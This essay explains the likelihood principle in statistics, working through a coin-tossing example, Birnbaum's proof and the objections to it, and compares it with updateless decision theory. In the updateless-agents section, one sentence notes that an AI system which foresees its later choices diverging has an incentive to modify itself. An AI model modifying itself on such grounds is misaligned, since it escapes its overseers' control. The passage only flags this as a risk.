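# Updateless agents and the likelihood principle in statistics

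## Two disputes about outcomes that never happened

The likelihood principle, a rule about statistical evidence, implies that what an experiment's data show does not depend on results that could have occurred but did not. Statisticians have argued over it since the 1960s because the significance tests scientists routinely use violate it. A separate dispute, in decision theory, concerns updateless agents, which choose a complete plan in advance and carry it out even where it made sense only because of situations they now know did not arise. Both disputes are about how much weight, if any, to give to things that did not happen.

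### Twelve tosses and two p-values

Someone tosses a coin with an unknown probability θ of landing heads and gets nine heads and three tails. The question is whether the coin is fair (θ = 1/2) or favours heads (θ > 1/2). The example goes back to Lindley and Phillips (1976). The online textbook section *The likelihood principle* retells it with the warning that the counts alone do not determine the probabilities, which also depend on how the tosser decided when to stop.

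Suppose first that the plan was to toss twelve times. Nine heads and three tails can come in 220 orders, each with probability θ⁹(1 − θ)³, so the probability of the result is 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³. Now suppose the plan was to toss until the third tail. The last toss must then be a tail, and the other two tails can fall anywhere among the first eleven tosses. That gives 55 orders, so the probability is 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³.

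A statistician testing whether the coin is fair would usually compute a p-value, the probability that a fair coin gives a result at least as extreme as the actual one, which here means at least as many heads. Under the first plan, those results are nine, ten, eleven or twelve heads, which occur in 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 299 of the 4,096 equally likely series of twelve tosses, so the p-value is 299/4096, about 0.073. Under the second plan, they are nine or more heads before the third tail, which happens exactly when the first eleven tosses contain at most two tails. This is true of 55 + 11 + 1 = 67 of the 2,048 equally likely series of eleven tosses, so the p-value is 67/2048, about 0.033. By the common convention of rejecting a hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, the second experimenter can reject fairness and the first cannot, although both saw nine heads and three tails.

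The two p-values differ only in the term for nine heads and three tails, which is 220/4096 under the first plan and 55/4096 under the second. More extreme results contribute 79/4096 under both plans, since "at least ten heads in twelve tosses" and "still no third tail after twelve tosses" are the same event. The difference consists of the 165 orders that end in a head. None of them occurred, because the actual series must have ended in a tail to fit both plans. Only the first plan allowed them, and that alone moves the p-value across the 5% line.

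In *Principles for Statistical Inference*, Rougier (2017) defines an experiment as a set of possible outcomes together with the probability f(x; θ) of each outcome x under every value of the unknown parameter θ. The set of possible outcomes, including those that did not occur, is the sample space. When x is fixed at the observed outcome and θ varies, f(x; θ) is the likelihood function. According to the likelihood principle, outcomes x₁ and x₂ of two experiments about the same parameter θ carry the same evidence about θ if there is a positive constant c such that f₁(x₁; θ) = c · f₂(x₂; θ) for every θ.

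For the coin, c is 4. The two likelihood functions have the same shape, so under the likelihood principle the two experimenters have identical evidence. The constant cancels when comparing values of θ, so the data are 3⁹/2¹² (about 4.8) times as probable if θ is 3/4 as if the coin is fair, whichever plan the tosser had.

Rougier also proves that the principle excludes certain methods. If we shift probability among the outcomes that did not occur, but keep the probability of the observed outcome the same for every θ, the likelihood function does not change. According to the principle, the evidence does not change either. Any method whose conclusion does change therefore violates the principle, and the p-value is such a method. None of this is a reason to accept the principle. The best-known reason is Birnbaum's 1962 theorem, which derives the principle from two premises that seem much less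 controversial.

### Three schools

The encyclopedia entry *Statistics, Foundations of* divides the field into frequentists, Bayesians and likelihoodists, and the coin separates them neatly enough.

Frequentists take probabilities to be long-run frequencies, or chances that show up as frequencies. A hypothesis is simply true or false and has no such frequency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) explains, so frequentists attach probabilities to procedures instead. They focus on the error probability, which is how often a procedure would mislead if people used it repeatedly. A test at the 5% level rejects a true hypothesis in at most 5% of repetitions. Calculating that figure requires the whole sample space, so a frequentist has to ask the coin tosser about the plan. Rougier, who accepts the likelihood principle, thinks the more interesting defence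 for a frequentist is wanting to control the error rate over a whole career. He is not persuaded by it, and would advise a client to look for a statistician who worries about the client's own problem.

Bayesians do give probabilities to hypotheses, as degrees of belief. They start with a prior, their distribution of belief over the values of θ before seeing the data, and end with a posterior, the distribution afterwards. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood function. A constant such as 220 or 55 cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one, so with a given prior the stopping plan doesn't affect the posterior. Under either plan, someone who starts by treating all values of θ as equally likely ends with a probability of about 0.046 that the coin does not favour heads.

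This agreement depends on where the prior comes from. Wolpert, in *Statistical Inference*, works through a similar example with seven successes and three failures. The p-values are 0.172 if the experimenter fixed ten trials in advance and 0.090 if the experimenter stopped at the third failure. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that θ is at most 1/2 is 0.113 in both cases. But some Bayesians prefer "objective" priors, which a formal rule generates from the experiment itself. The most familiar, Jeffreys' rule, involves an average over the entire sample space, including outcomes that nobody observed. The two designs therefore get different priors, and the posterior probabilities are about 0.102 and 0.070. So not all Bayesians obey the likelihood principle, though those who settle their prior independently of the design do.

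Likelihoodists, among them Ian Hacking, A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall, want to measure evidence by the likelihood function alone, with no prior and no error probabilities. Their central rule, the law of likelihood, says that data support hypothesis A over hypothesis B if they are more probable under A, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. For the coin, the largest likelihood ratio for any value of θ against fairness is 4.8. Royall's suggested benchmarks include 8 and 32, so a likelihoodist would call this fairly weak evidence against fairness, even in the version where the frequentist rejects fairness at the 5% level. Pure likelihoodists are rare, and Rougier remarks that the approach has appealed more to philosophers and physicists than to working statisticians, partly because its standard estimates can behave badly in practice.

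### Updating, or choosing a policy

The second dispute is about how an agent should choose an action when it will observe something first. An updating agent waits for the observation, conditions its beliefs on it, and picks the action with the highest expected utility under the new beliefs. An updateless agent instead chooses a policy, a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation it might make. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, then does whatever that policy prescribes for the observation it gets. Wei Dai proposed the updateless approach in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion is about artificial intelligence.

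LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which an updating agent and an updateless agent act differently. Alice announces that if Bob steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. Bob steals something small anyway. Revenge would now do Alice more harm than good, so an updating Alice lets the matter go. An updateless Alice evaluates the whole policy of following through on threats. If people like Bob seldom steal from someone with that policy, she rarely has to take revenge and her property is safe the rest of the time, so she follows through. The policy benefits her in the case where the threat worked and Bob stayed away. Once he has stolen, that case is a forgone branch, meaning something that was possible earlier but that Alice now knows did not happen. Counterfactual mugging, the thought experiment that dominates this literature, has the same structure. An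 agent must decide whether to pay after a coin toss, when it would have been rewarded for being the kind of agent that pays only if the coin had landed the other way.

The forum's interest in such cases is partly practical. If an AI system can foresee that its later choices will differ from the ones it would commit to now, it has an incentive to modify itself, and self-modification is risky.

Updateless Alice's revenge depends on an outcome that never happened, in which Bob stayed at home, just as the frequentist's verdict in the coin example depends on 165 sequences of heads and tails that never came up. The two literatures have developed largely separately, so working out whether Alice and the frequentist are making the same mistake, or any mistake at all, requires drawing on both.

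### Evidence, belief and action

Much of the confusion in this area comes from running together three questions that Royall separated: what do the data show, what should I believe, and how should I act? According to *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)*, a critical blog post by the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2014), Royall assigned likelihood ratios to the first question, Bayesian posteriors to the second, and frequentist tests, with their guarantees about long-run performance, to the third.

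Evidence and belief need separate treatment, as an example with playing cards shows. Someone shuffles a deck, turns over the top card and finds the ace of diamonds. This was certain if the deck consists of 52 aces of diamonds, and had a probability of 1/52 if the deck is normal. By the law of likelihood, the card therefore favours the trick deck by a factor of 52, and any other card would have favoured a different trick deck just as strongly. Critics find that absurd. Royall replied that they are confusing evidence with belief. Someone who gave that particular trick deck odds of one in a million beforehand should now give it odds of about one in 19,000, which is a large shift but still leaves the idea close to incredible. The reply seems right as far as it goes, though it relies on prior beliefs, which Royall's own account of evidence leaves out.

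The right action also depends on what is at stake. The Bayesian who is about 95% sure that the coin favours heads should swap it for another, since that takes almost no effort. On the same evidence and with the same belief, the Bayesian should not accuse the coin's owner of cheating if a false accusation does fifty times as much harm as a correct one does good, because the expected harm is then more than twice the expected benefit.

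A rule can also be good for action on average and still misreport the evidence in a particular case. Wolpert gives an example with three possible outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if θ = 0 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.990 |
| Probability if θ = 1 | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.010 |

A test that rejects θ = 0 after outcome 1 or outcome 2 errs only 1% of the time, whether θ is 0 or 1. But it rejects θ = 0 after outcome 1 even though that outcome is nine times as probable under θ = 0 as under θ = 1. Its error rates are low almost entirely because of how it handles the other two outcomes.

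Mayo rejects all three of Royall's answers, and the one about evidence most firmly. A likelihood ratio only compares one hypothesis with another, so a scientist cannot use it to determine whether there is good evidence for a given claim, and the result depends on the rival chosen. She holds that error probabilities are part of what makes data good evidence, because apparent support for a claim is worth little if the method would probably have produced it even if the claim were false. Michael Lew, one of her readers, proposed a compromise in the discussion under the post. He suggested that scientists weigh both the likelihood function, which shows the strength of the evidence, and the error rates, which show something more like its reliability, without merging them into one number. Mayo replies to people who want to deal with error rates at a later stage that drawing the inference is already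 the later stage. The three-way division is therefore useful, but frequentists like Mayo will not agree that error probabilities belong only under action.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerzy Neyman, who developed the modern theory of tests with Egon Pearson, took a strictly behavioural view of a test, as a rule for accepting and rejecting hypotheses whose error rates describe the results of following it. On this view, a test is a policy that the statistician picks before seeing the data and that assigns an action to each point in the sample space. Neyman's frequentist then looks similar to the updateless agent, though the frequentist rates policies by their error probabilities and the agent rates them by expected utility under a prior. Mayo's frequentist, however, makes a claim about evidence and contradicts the likelihood principle outright. It is less clear that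 the updateless agent contradicts the principle, since it can agree with an ordinary Bayesian about what the data show and what to believe, and still act differently. There is a contradiction only if a principle about evidence also constrains what an agent may do.

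## Birnbaum's derivation of the likelihood principle

In December 1961 the statistician Allan Birnbaum presented a proof that the likelihood principle follows from two premises that most frequentists already accepted. In an earlier paper, *On the Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Birnbaum 1961), he had considered only experiments in which θ has two possible values and promised to extend the results. The extension appeared in 1962 under the same main title. If the proof is right, a frequentist who holds that the coin tosser's stopping plan affects the evidence has to give up one of the premises.

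### Evidence without a definition

Birnbaum wrote Ev(E, x) for the evidential meaning of outcome x in experiment E. He did not specify what sort of thing that meaning is or choose among the many forms in which statisticians report evidence. He only stated conditions under which two evidential meanings are the same. Rougier advises readers who find this too abstract to replace Ev with a particular kind of report, such as a 95% confidence interval. An equation between two Ev's then means that the statistician should report the same interval in both cases. Principles of this form exclude methods that give different reports where the evidence is the same, but they don't determine which report to make.

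The notation includes the experiment E as well as the outcome x, so it allows evidence to depend on the whole sample space. It therefore does not beg the question against frequentists.

In this notation, the likelihood principle is that Ev(E₁, x₁) = Ev(E₂, x₂) whenever x₁ and x₂ have proportional likelihood functions.

Birnbaum's first premise, the sufficiency principle, concerns summaries of the data. A summary T is sufficient if, given its value, the probability of each full outcome does not depend on θ. Suppose someone tosses a coin twelve times and records the order of heads and tails. Given nine heads, each of the 220 possible orders has probability 1/220, whatever θ is. The number of heads is therefore a sufficient statistic, and the order contains no further information about θ. Under this principle, if T is sufficient in E and T(x) = T(x′), then Ev(E, x) = Ev(E, x′). Birnbaum's own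 version also covered the experiment in which the statistician sees only T, but the proof does not need this.

The second premise, the conditionality principle, concerns mixtures. In a mixture M, a chance mechanism that does not depend on θ picks one of two experiments, E₁ or E₂, and the experimenter performs it, knowing which one it is. The outcome is a pair (j, x), where j is the number of the experiment and x is its result. The principle is that Ev(M, (j, x)) = Ev(Eⱼ, x), meaning that the evidence is the same as if the other experiment had never been an option.

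The philosopher Ronald Giere, once Birnbaum's research associate, reports Birnbaum's informal versions of these principles in *Allan Birnbaum's Conception of Statistical Evidence* (1977). In these versions, conditionality is the irrelevance of experiments "not actually performed", and the likelihood principle is the irrelevance of outcomes "not actually observed". Surprisingly, the theorem shows that anyone who accepts conditionality and sufficiency must also accept the likelihood principle.

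### Cox's two instruments

Much of the appeal of conditionality comes from an example in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (Cox, 1958). Cox used two populations with different variances, but statisticians now usually present the example with two measuring instruments.

Let θ be the number of grams by which a package exceeds its stated weight. An experimenter flips a fair coin to choose one of two scales, then weighs the package once. The errors have a standard deviation of 100 grams on the imprecise scale and 1 gram on the precise one. The experimenter knows which scale was chosen and wants to test θ = 0 at the 5% level, with the highest possible chance of rejecting it if the package is 100 grams too heavy.

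A conditional test treats each scale separately. It rejects θ = 0 if the reading exceeds 1.64 standard deviations of the scale in use, which is 164 grams on the imprecise scale and 1.64 grams on the precise one. The rate of false rejections is 5% on each scale.

But Cox shows that another test is more powerful over the whole sample space, which includes both results of the coin flip. It rejects above 1.28 standard deviations (128 grams) on the imprecise scale and above 5 standard deviations (5 grams) on the precise one. False rejections then occur about 10% of the time on the imprecise scale and almost never on the precise one, so the average is still 5%. If the package is 100 grams too heavy, the precise scale will almost certainly detect it under either test, while the chance of detecting it on the imprecise scale rises from about 26% to 39%. Overall power therefore rises from about 63%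 to 69%.

Suppose the coin picks the imprecise scale and the reading is 140 grams. The unconditional test rejects θ = 0, and its stated level is 5% only because the experimenter might have used a much better scale. On the precise scale, a reading of 4 grams is four standard deviations from zero, yet the unconditional test does not reject. Cox accepted such a test for someone who wants a rule with specified long-run properties, though he doubted that the specification was sensible here. He thought the test "surely no good" for finding out what the data in hand show. The unconditional test is the more powerful policy, but it misrepresents the evidence from either reading.

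Deborah Mayo retells the example as a joke in *67 Years of Cox’s (1958) Chestnut* (2025). In her version, a frequentist flips a coin to choose between a scale that is always right and one that is right only half the time. She knows she used the less reliable scale, but claims that her method is right 75% of the time, the average for the two scales.

Most frequentists did not want to defend her, and accepting conditionality did not seem to require giving anything up. The conditional test is still a frequentist test, because it uses the error probabilities of the scale that did the weighing. Cox offered the example as guidance on choosing the right sample space, and he tied it to R. A. Fisher's idea of an ancillary statistic, a feature of the data whose distribution does not depend on θ. The coin flip is ancillary, so its result alone gives no information about the package. Statisticians already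 reason this way in regression, where they treat the values of the explanatory variable as fixed even if those values came from random sampling. In *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, Mayo (2014) gives a more philosophical reason for conditioning, which is that a sampling distribution should help avoid misleading inferences in the case at hand as well as keep error rates low over many cases. She also notes that support for conditioning was never unanimous, since the Neyman–Pearson theory of tests allows choosing the procedure that does best on average over both scales.

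The problem can arise without a coin flip. In their 1988 monograph, also titled *The likelihood principle*, James Berger and Robert Wolpert describe two independent readings, each of which equals θ − 1 or θ + 1 with probability 1/2. If the readings differ, θ is halfway between them. If they agree, θ is one above or one below their shared value, and the statistician can only guess which. A procedure that takes the midpoint when the readings differ and guesses when they agree is right 75% of the time. But once the readings are in, the statistician knows whether the answer is certain or a guess, and Berger and Wolpert think that reporting 75% would be silly. Whether the readings agree is ancillary, like the choice of scale.

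### The proof

In the coin example, E₁ is the plan to toss twelve times and E₂ is the plan to toss until the third tail. Nine heads and three tails is outcome x₁ of E₁ and outcome x₂ of E₂. The probability of x₁ is 220L and the probability of x₂ is 55L, where L = θ⁹(1 − θ)³.

The derivation begins with a hypothetical mixture M of the two plans. The experimenter flips a second coin, known to be fair, and carries out E₁ if it lands heads and E₂ if it lands tails. The outcome (1, x₁) has probability ½ × 220L = 110L, and (2, x₂) has probability ½ × 55L = 27.5L. Nobody needs to have run M. It serves only to put both outcomes in a single experiment, because the sufficiency principle applies only to outcomes of the same experiment.

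Next, we define a statistic T that merges these two outcomes. If either occurs, T is "nine heads and three tails", without the plan. For every other outcome of M, T is the complete outcome, including the plan.

To prove that T is sufficient, we have to show that someone who knows T learns nothing more about θ from the full outcome. This is trivial except for the merged pair. The pair has a total probability of 137.5L, so given that one of the two outcomes occurred, the chance that it came from the twelve-toss plan is 110L/137.5L. The factor L cancels, so the chance is 0.8 whatever the value of θ.

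To see the same point another way, suppose an assistant sees only the merged result, rolls a ten-sided die, and fills in "twelve tosses" on a roll of 1 to 8 and "third tail" on a 9 or 10. For every value of θ, the assistant's records have exactly the same probabilities as the true ones. The roll doesn't depend on the coin, so the missing detail can't have contained any information about the coin either.

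As T is sufficient and has the same value for both outcomes, the sufficiency principle gives

Ev(M, (1, x₁)) = Ev(M, (2, x₂)).

Now apply conditionality to each side:

Ev(M, (1, x₁)) = Ev(E₁, x₁)

Ev(M, (2, x₂)) = Ev(E₂, x₂).

Together, the three equations give Ev(E₁, x₁) = Ev(E₂, x₂), so the two coin tossers have the same evidence. The argument works for any two outcomes with proportional likelihood functions. If f₁(x₁; θ) = c · f₂(x₂; θ), the merged outcome comes from E₁ with probability c/(1 + c), which does not depend on θ.

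Conversely, the likelihood principle implies conditionality, because the likelihood function of (j, x) in the mixture is half that of x in Eⱼ. It also implies sufficiency, because two outcomes with the same value of a sufficient statistic have proportional likelihood functions.

The ordinary use of p-values conflicts with the premises. In M, a statistician who reports 0.073 after (1, x₁) and 0.033 after (2, x₂) respects conditionality, but gives different reports for two outcomes that share the value of a sufficient statistic. Reporting the average, about 0.053, in both cases would satisfy sufficiency, but that average depends on an experiment that nobody performed, as does the 75% in Mayo's joke. In *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, Peña and Berger (2017) use the same kind of mixture to defend the proof against Mayo's criticism.

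Later authors reached the same conclusion from different premises. Rougier replaces sufficiency with a weaker requirement, that two outcomes of one experiment carry the same evidence if they are equally probable under every θ. He derives this from two further principles, that nothing outside the statistical model matters and that the labels on the outcomes don't matter either. If two outcomes always have the same probability, swapping their labels leaves the experiment unchanged. In the coin example, if the mixture gives the twelve-toss plan a chance of 1/5 and the third-tail plan 4/5, both outcomes have probability 44L and the proof needs no merged statistic. In 1986 Michael Evans, Donald Fraser and Georges Monette derived the likelihood principle from a generalised conditionality principle alone. If conditionality is restricted to fifty-fifty mixtures, as in the proof above, sufficiency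 is still needed.

The theorem assumes that the statistical model is true, so it does not rule out using the data to check the model. It also requires that θ be the same unknown in both experiments and that the choice of experiment carry no information about θ. If the tosser chose to wait for the third tail because of a private tip that the coin favours heads, that choice would be evidence about θ. The simple proof also assumes a discrete sample space, though Berger and Wolpert extend it to continuous ones and agree with those who hold that every real measurement is discrete.

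### What the theorem would rule out

P-values violate the likelihood principle, as the coin's two p-values illustrate, so anyone who accepts the theorem must give them up as measures of evidence. The same is true of confidence levels. A one-sided 95% confidence interval for θ starts at about 0.47 under the twelve-toss plan and at about 0.53 under the third-tail plan, so only the second interval excludes a fair coin. Requiring estimates to be unbiased also violates the principle. An estimator is unbiased if its average over the sample space equals the true value, whatever that value is. The unbiased estimate of θ is 9/12, or 0.75, for the twelve-toss plan and 9/11, or about 0.82, for the third-tail plan, where the formula leaves out the last toss because it had to be a tail. A statistician who wants an unbiased estimate must therefore give different answers for outcomes with the same likelihood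 function. Mayo quotes a 1968 article in which Birnbaum himself listed the concepts the principle rules out, including even the standard error of an estimate.

Frequentists could still use many of their procedures. Maximum likelihood, which estimates θ as the value that makes the data most probable, gives 0.75 under both plans. Berger and Wolpert, who wrote their monograph to promote the principle, grant that most classical procedures work very well much of the time. They also grant that someone who conditions on the data would often choose the same procedures for other reasons. But they argue that violating the principle often leads to very misleading conclusions in significance tests and in much of the analysis of experiments with flexible stopping rules.

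### Savage's welcome and Birnbaum's retreat

Birnbaum presented the paper at a special discussion meeting of the American Statistical Association in New York. In *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making*, written for the same meeting, Neyman (1962) describes the meeting's two sessions as concerned with a single domain, the one associated with Bayes. L. J. Savage, the leading Bayesian in the discussion, called Birnbaum's paper "a landmark in statistics" and said it would be hard to name even a handful of comparable events. He had taken Bayesian statistics seriously only after recognising the likelihood principle, and he expected others to do the same.

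Savage's enthusiasm is easy to understand, because Bayesians with a fixed prior already obey the principle, and not only for the coin. Let π(θ) be the prior, and suppose that f₁(x₁; θ) = c · f₂(x₂; θ) for every θ. Then, summing over all possible values t of the parameter,

p(θ | x₁) = π(θ) f₁(x₁; θ) / Σ π(t) f₁(x₁; t)

= c π(θ) f₂(x₂; θ) / c Σ π(t) f₂(x₂; t) = p(θ | x₂).

For a continuous parameter, an integral replaces the sum. Birnbaum thus derived a characteristic consequence of Bayesian inference from premises that don't involve a prior. Berger and Wolpert recommend that fellow Bayesians use the principle to win people over before raising the emotionally charged subject of priors.

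In *The likelihood principle*, Berger and Wolpert also describe a position between the frequentist and the Bayesian, that of a "frequentist Bayesian". This person uses a prior to find the best procedure, and computes posteriors because that is a convenient way to find it, but judges accuracy by the procedure's average performance over all the data that might have occurred. The calculations can all match an ordinary Bayesian's. Berger and Wolpert still think the likelihood principle is an objection to this position, because a frequentist Bayesian reports a pre-data average as the accuracy of a conclusion drawn from particular data.

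Few non-Bayesian statisticians followed Savage, and Birnbaum soon changed his mind. In 1962 he had endorsed the likelihood principle, with qualifications, as a characterisation of evidence. By 1964, according to Giere, he was arguing in an unpublished manuscript that an adequate account of evidence must also make systematic error impossible, meaning that there should be no value of θ for which the experiment would probably produce "strong evidence" against that value. He found this requirement incompatible with conditionality, and therefore with the likelihood principle, except where θ has only two possible values.

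Birnbaum thought that likelihood and control of error were both essential to a concept of evidence but could not be combined, though he did not conclude that the theorem was wrong. He considered the Bayesian alternative formally complete but thought it relied on priors with no adequate interpretation in scientific research. In a later letter to *Nature* he wrote that he was "not now" among the modern exponents of likelihood, and he crossed out "now" on the copies he sent to colleagues.

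## Objections to the derivation and the replies

A frequentist who thinks the coin tosser's stopping plan matters has to find fault with Birnbaum's proof. The earliest critics narrowed one of its premises. Later critics argued that the conclusion does not follow from the premises, or that the proof establishes a weaker result than Birnbaum thought.

### Narrower premises

One option is to give up conditionality altogether. *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle* (Gandenberger 2015) gives an example in which this would be awkward. John uses his thermometer to test whether a sample is above 0°C, and his result is barely statistically significant. A colleague tests an identical sample with an equally precise thermometer and gets the same reading. But she won the use of her thermometer in a coin toss, and would otherwise have had a much worse one. If conditionality is false, John can tell her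 that her result is not significant, because the most powerful test over both thermometers sets a stricter threshold for the better one. By the same reasoning, John's result may not be significant either if he won his thermometer in a bet ten years ago.

Cox accepted the unconditional test for someone who wants a rule with specified long-run properties. Peña and Berger describe a realistic case in which a factory repeatedly tests its production line with whichever of two instruments is free and wants to limit its overall rate of false alarms.

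In 1970 the statistician James Durbin proposed, as a compromise, conditioning only on ancillary statistics that are functions of a minimal sufficient statistic. A minimal sufficient statistic is the shortest summary of the data that keeps all the information about θ, and it gives two outcomes the same value exactly when their likelihood functions are proportional. In Birnbaum's mixture, it gives nine heads and three tails the same value under both plans, so the choice of plan is not a function of it. Durbin's rule therefore forbids conditioning on the plan, and the proof can no longer equate the evidence from the mixture with the evidence from the plan that was carried out.

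The rule addresses a real oddity in the proof. Evans, Fraser and Monette (1986) pointed out that Birnbaum uses sufficiency to discard the record of which plan was carried out, then uses conditionality to condition on that same record. In *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, Evans (2013) summarises their complaint as a contradiction between the two principles at this point.

But Durbin's rule makes the analysis depend on trivial details. L. J. Savage objected that two experiments could differ "only microscopically" and yet require very different conclusions. In the coin example, suppose the third-tail experimenter has a one-in-a-billion chance of misreading any given head as a tail. The two likelihood functions are no longer exactly proportional, so the minimal sufficient statistic distinguishes the two plans and the rule allows conditioning again. A frequentist who conditions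 whenever the rule allows it would then report a p-value of about 0.033 for the third-tail result, compared with about 0.053 if misreading were impossible.

In 1975 John Kalbfleisch proposed restricting sufficiency instead. He distinguished two kinds of ancillary. An experimental ancillary records the result of an actual random procedure, such as the coin flip that picks one of Cox's scales. A mathematical ancillary, such as whether the two readings agree in Berger and Wolpert's example, has a fixed distribution only because of the form of the model. Under his proposal, the statistician first conditions on any experimental ancillary, then reduces the data to a sufficient statistic, and only then conditions on mathematical ancillaries. In Birnbaum's mixture, this means conditioning on the plan first, which leaves no outcome from the other plan to merge with the observed one.

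This seemingly natural order of work relies on a distinction that the statistical model does not contain. Two experiments can have the same sample space and probabilities but require different treatment because somebody flipped a physical coin in only one of them. Gandenberger doubts that anyone can state the distinction precisely. Evans, in his 2014 *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, adds that in some problems conditioning on an ancillary seems essential for sensible results even though no physical step in the sampling corresponds to the ancillary.

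Peña and Berger have a more general worry about rules based on ancillaries. Suppose the chance of reading too high in the example with two readings depends on θ, but only by a factor of order 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Whether the readings agree is then no longer ancillary, so a principle about ancillaries doesn't cover the case, even though nothing has changed for any practical purpose. They also know of no restricted principle that always picks out one ancillary to condition on.

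### A proof that avoids the restrictions

Gandenberger designed his proof so that neither Durbin's restriction nor Kalbfleisch's would block it. One premise, experimental conditionality, is the conditionality principle for mixtures of any number of experiments with any known probabilities. The other, weak ancillary realisability, replaces sufficiency.

He motivates it with a spinner that has four regions, R₁, R₂, S₁ and S₂, whose sizes are unknown except that R₁ and R₂ together cover half the spinner. One way to gather data is to spin it once. Another is to flip a fair coin, then spin a spinner with only the R regions if the coin lands heads, or one with only the S regions if it lands tails, with the regions in the same proportions as before. Each region has the same probability under both procedures, so it is hard to see how knowing which procedure produced the result "R₁" could help anyone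 estimate the sizes.

In some one-stage experiments, a set of outcomes has a known probability p, whatever θ is. The general premise is that the outcomes of such an experiment carry the same evidence as those of a two-stage experiment, in which a coin with bias p first decides whether the result will come from that set or from the rest.

To apply this to the coin tosser, let P be the probability of nine heads under the twelve-toss plan, which is 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³. Gandenberger constructs a hypothetical one-stage experiment with these probabilities:

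| | First column | Other columns |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | ½P | Half the probability of each other number of heads |
| Bottom row | ½ − ½P | ½P, divided between two outcomes |

The top row and the first column each add up to ½ for every θ. The premise therefore applies in two ways, both involving the top-left cell.

Divided by rows, the experiment is a fair coin flip that leads, after heads, to the twelve-toss plan. The top-left cell corresponds to nine heads, so it carries the same evidence as nine heads in twelve tosses, by realisability and then conditionality. Divided by columns, the experiment is a fair coin flip that leads, after heads, to a single trial that succeeds with probability P and otherwise fails. The top-left cell corresponds to success, so it also carries the same evidence as a success in that trial. Nine heads in twelve tosses and a success in the single trial therefore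 carry the same evidence.

A similar table for the third-tail plan has a top row that adds up to 4/5 and a first column that adds up to 1/5. Its top-left cell has probability 4/5 × 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³ = P/5, so conditioning on the first column gives the same single trial, with probability P of success. Both coin tossers have the evidence that a success in this trial would provide, so their evidence is the same.

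Kalbfleisch's restriction does not affect this proof, because the proof does not use sufficiency and applies realisability only to one-stage experiments. Durbin's restriction is why Gandenberger divides the ½P in the bottom row into ½(P − m) and ½m, where m is the smallest value that P takes for any θ. As a single outcome, the ½P would have the same likelihood function as the top-left cell, and Durbin's restriction would forbid conditioning on the row. The division works only if m is above zero, and m is zero for the coin if θ can be 1. A different division, such as ½P² and ½P(1 − P), would avoid this difficulty.

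The statistician Christian Hennig accepts the proof as mathematics but sees no reason for a frequentist to accept realisability. In Gandenberger and Hennig's *Blogging Birnbaum's Proof* (2013), he objects that the table is tailored to the result that occurred. Frequentists calculate error probabilities for a repeatable procedure, without assuming they know its outcome. Gandenberger replies that different results need different tables, but that this only matters to someone already committed to sampling distributions. Anyone who finds the premises more convincing than that commitment can take the clash as an objection to frequentist methods.

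The spinner example makes a single division of an experiment seem harmless, but the proof relies on two different divisions of the same experiment. It treats the results of both as equivalent to the original, and so to each other. Gandenberger considers a spinner with two such divisions and finds that the intuition still holds. Evans's criticism of conditionality, discussed below, gives a frequentist some reason to hesitate.

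Even so, Gandenberger concludes only that frequentist methods do not track evidence, not that scientists should abandon them. His conclusion counts against these methods only if a good method must track evidence. He goes further in his dissertation, *Two Principles of Evidence and Their Implications* (Gandenberger, 2015), where he argues that basic frequentist commitments do not require many of the usual violations of the likelihood principle, and supports wider use of Bayesian methods despite the difficulty of choosing priors.

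### Mayo's challenge to the logic

Mayo leaves the premises unrestricted and argues that a frequentist can hold both and still deny the conclusion. Her conditionality principle is an instruction about which sampling distribution to use. If we know which plan the experimenter carried out, we should calculate the p-value for that plan, not average over a mixture. For the coin tosser, that means reporting 0.073 or 0.033, even if a coin flip decided between the plans.

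Mayo's sufficiency principle applies within a given experiment and its sampling distribution. If we calculate over the mixture, both outcomes get the averaged p-value of 0.053. She accepts this as correct for the mixture, but denies that the mixture is the right experiment to use once we know the plan.

This frequentist accepts that the two outcomes have the same p-value over the mixture and that she should not use it. She reports the p-value for the plan that was used, 0.073 or 0.033, and so violates the likelihood principle without contradicting herself. To derive the principle, Birnbaum would have to equate the mixture's p-value of 0.053 with the p-value for each plan, which Mayo's conditionality principle forbids. Mayo concludes that his argument is either unsound, because it applies two conflicting instructions to the same data, or circular, because it assumes that the p-values never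 differ.

Mayo also objects to the use of a hypothetical mixture. If it is irrelevant that a coin flip might have led to a different plan, then imagining such a flip should not change the inference. And if the statistician replaces the full record with the merged outcome, it shows only that the experimenter used one plan or the other, but conditionality requires knowing which one.

Several statisticians replied in 2014 under the shared title *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*. Dawid (2014) holds that Mayo's refutation fails because she interprets conditionality differently from Birnbaum. Mayo defines the merging statistic so that, when the third-tail plan was carried out, its value is the matching result of the twelve-toss plan, which makes the proof seem to rely on an experiment that did not take place. Bjørnstad (2014) points out that this label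 is arbitrary and that the value could just as well be the proportion of successes. The full outcome still includes the plan that was carried out, and sufficiency only equates the evidence from two such outcomes.

Peña and Berger identify the shift in meaning most exactly, and they find it in sufficiency. They distinguish the output of a method when applied to an experiment from the inference that a person finally draws. Three combinations are possible:

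- If both principles are about final inferences, the frequentist who reports 0.073 and 0.033 within the mixture satisfies conditionality but violates sufficiency.
- If both are about outputs, the p-value formula satisfies sufficiency by giving 0.053 to both outcomes of the mixture. But it violates conditionality, because it gives 0.073 and 0.033 when applied to the plans separately.
- If sufficiency is about outputs and conditionality is about final inferences, the frequentist can satisfy both and violate the likelihood principle. This is Mayo's combination.

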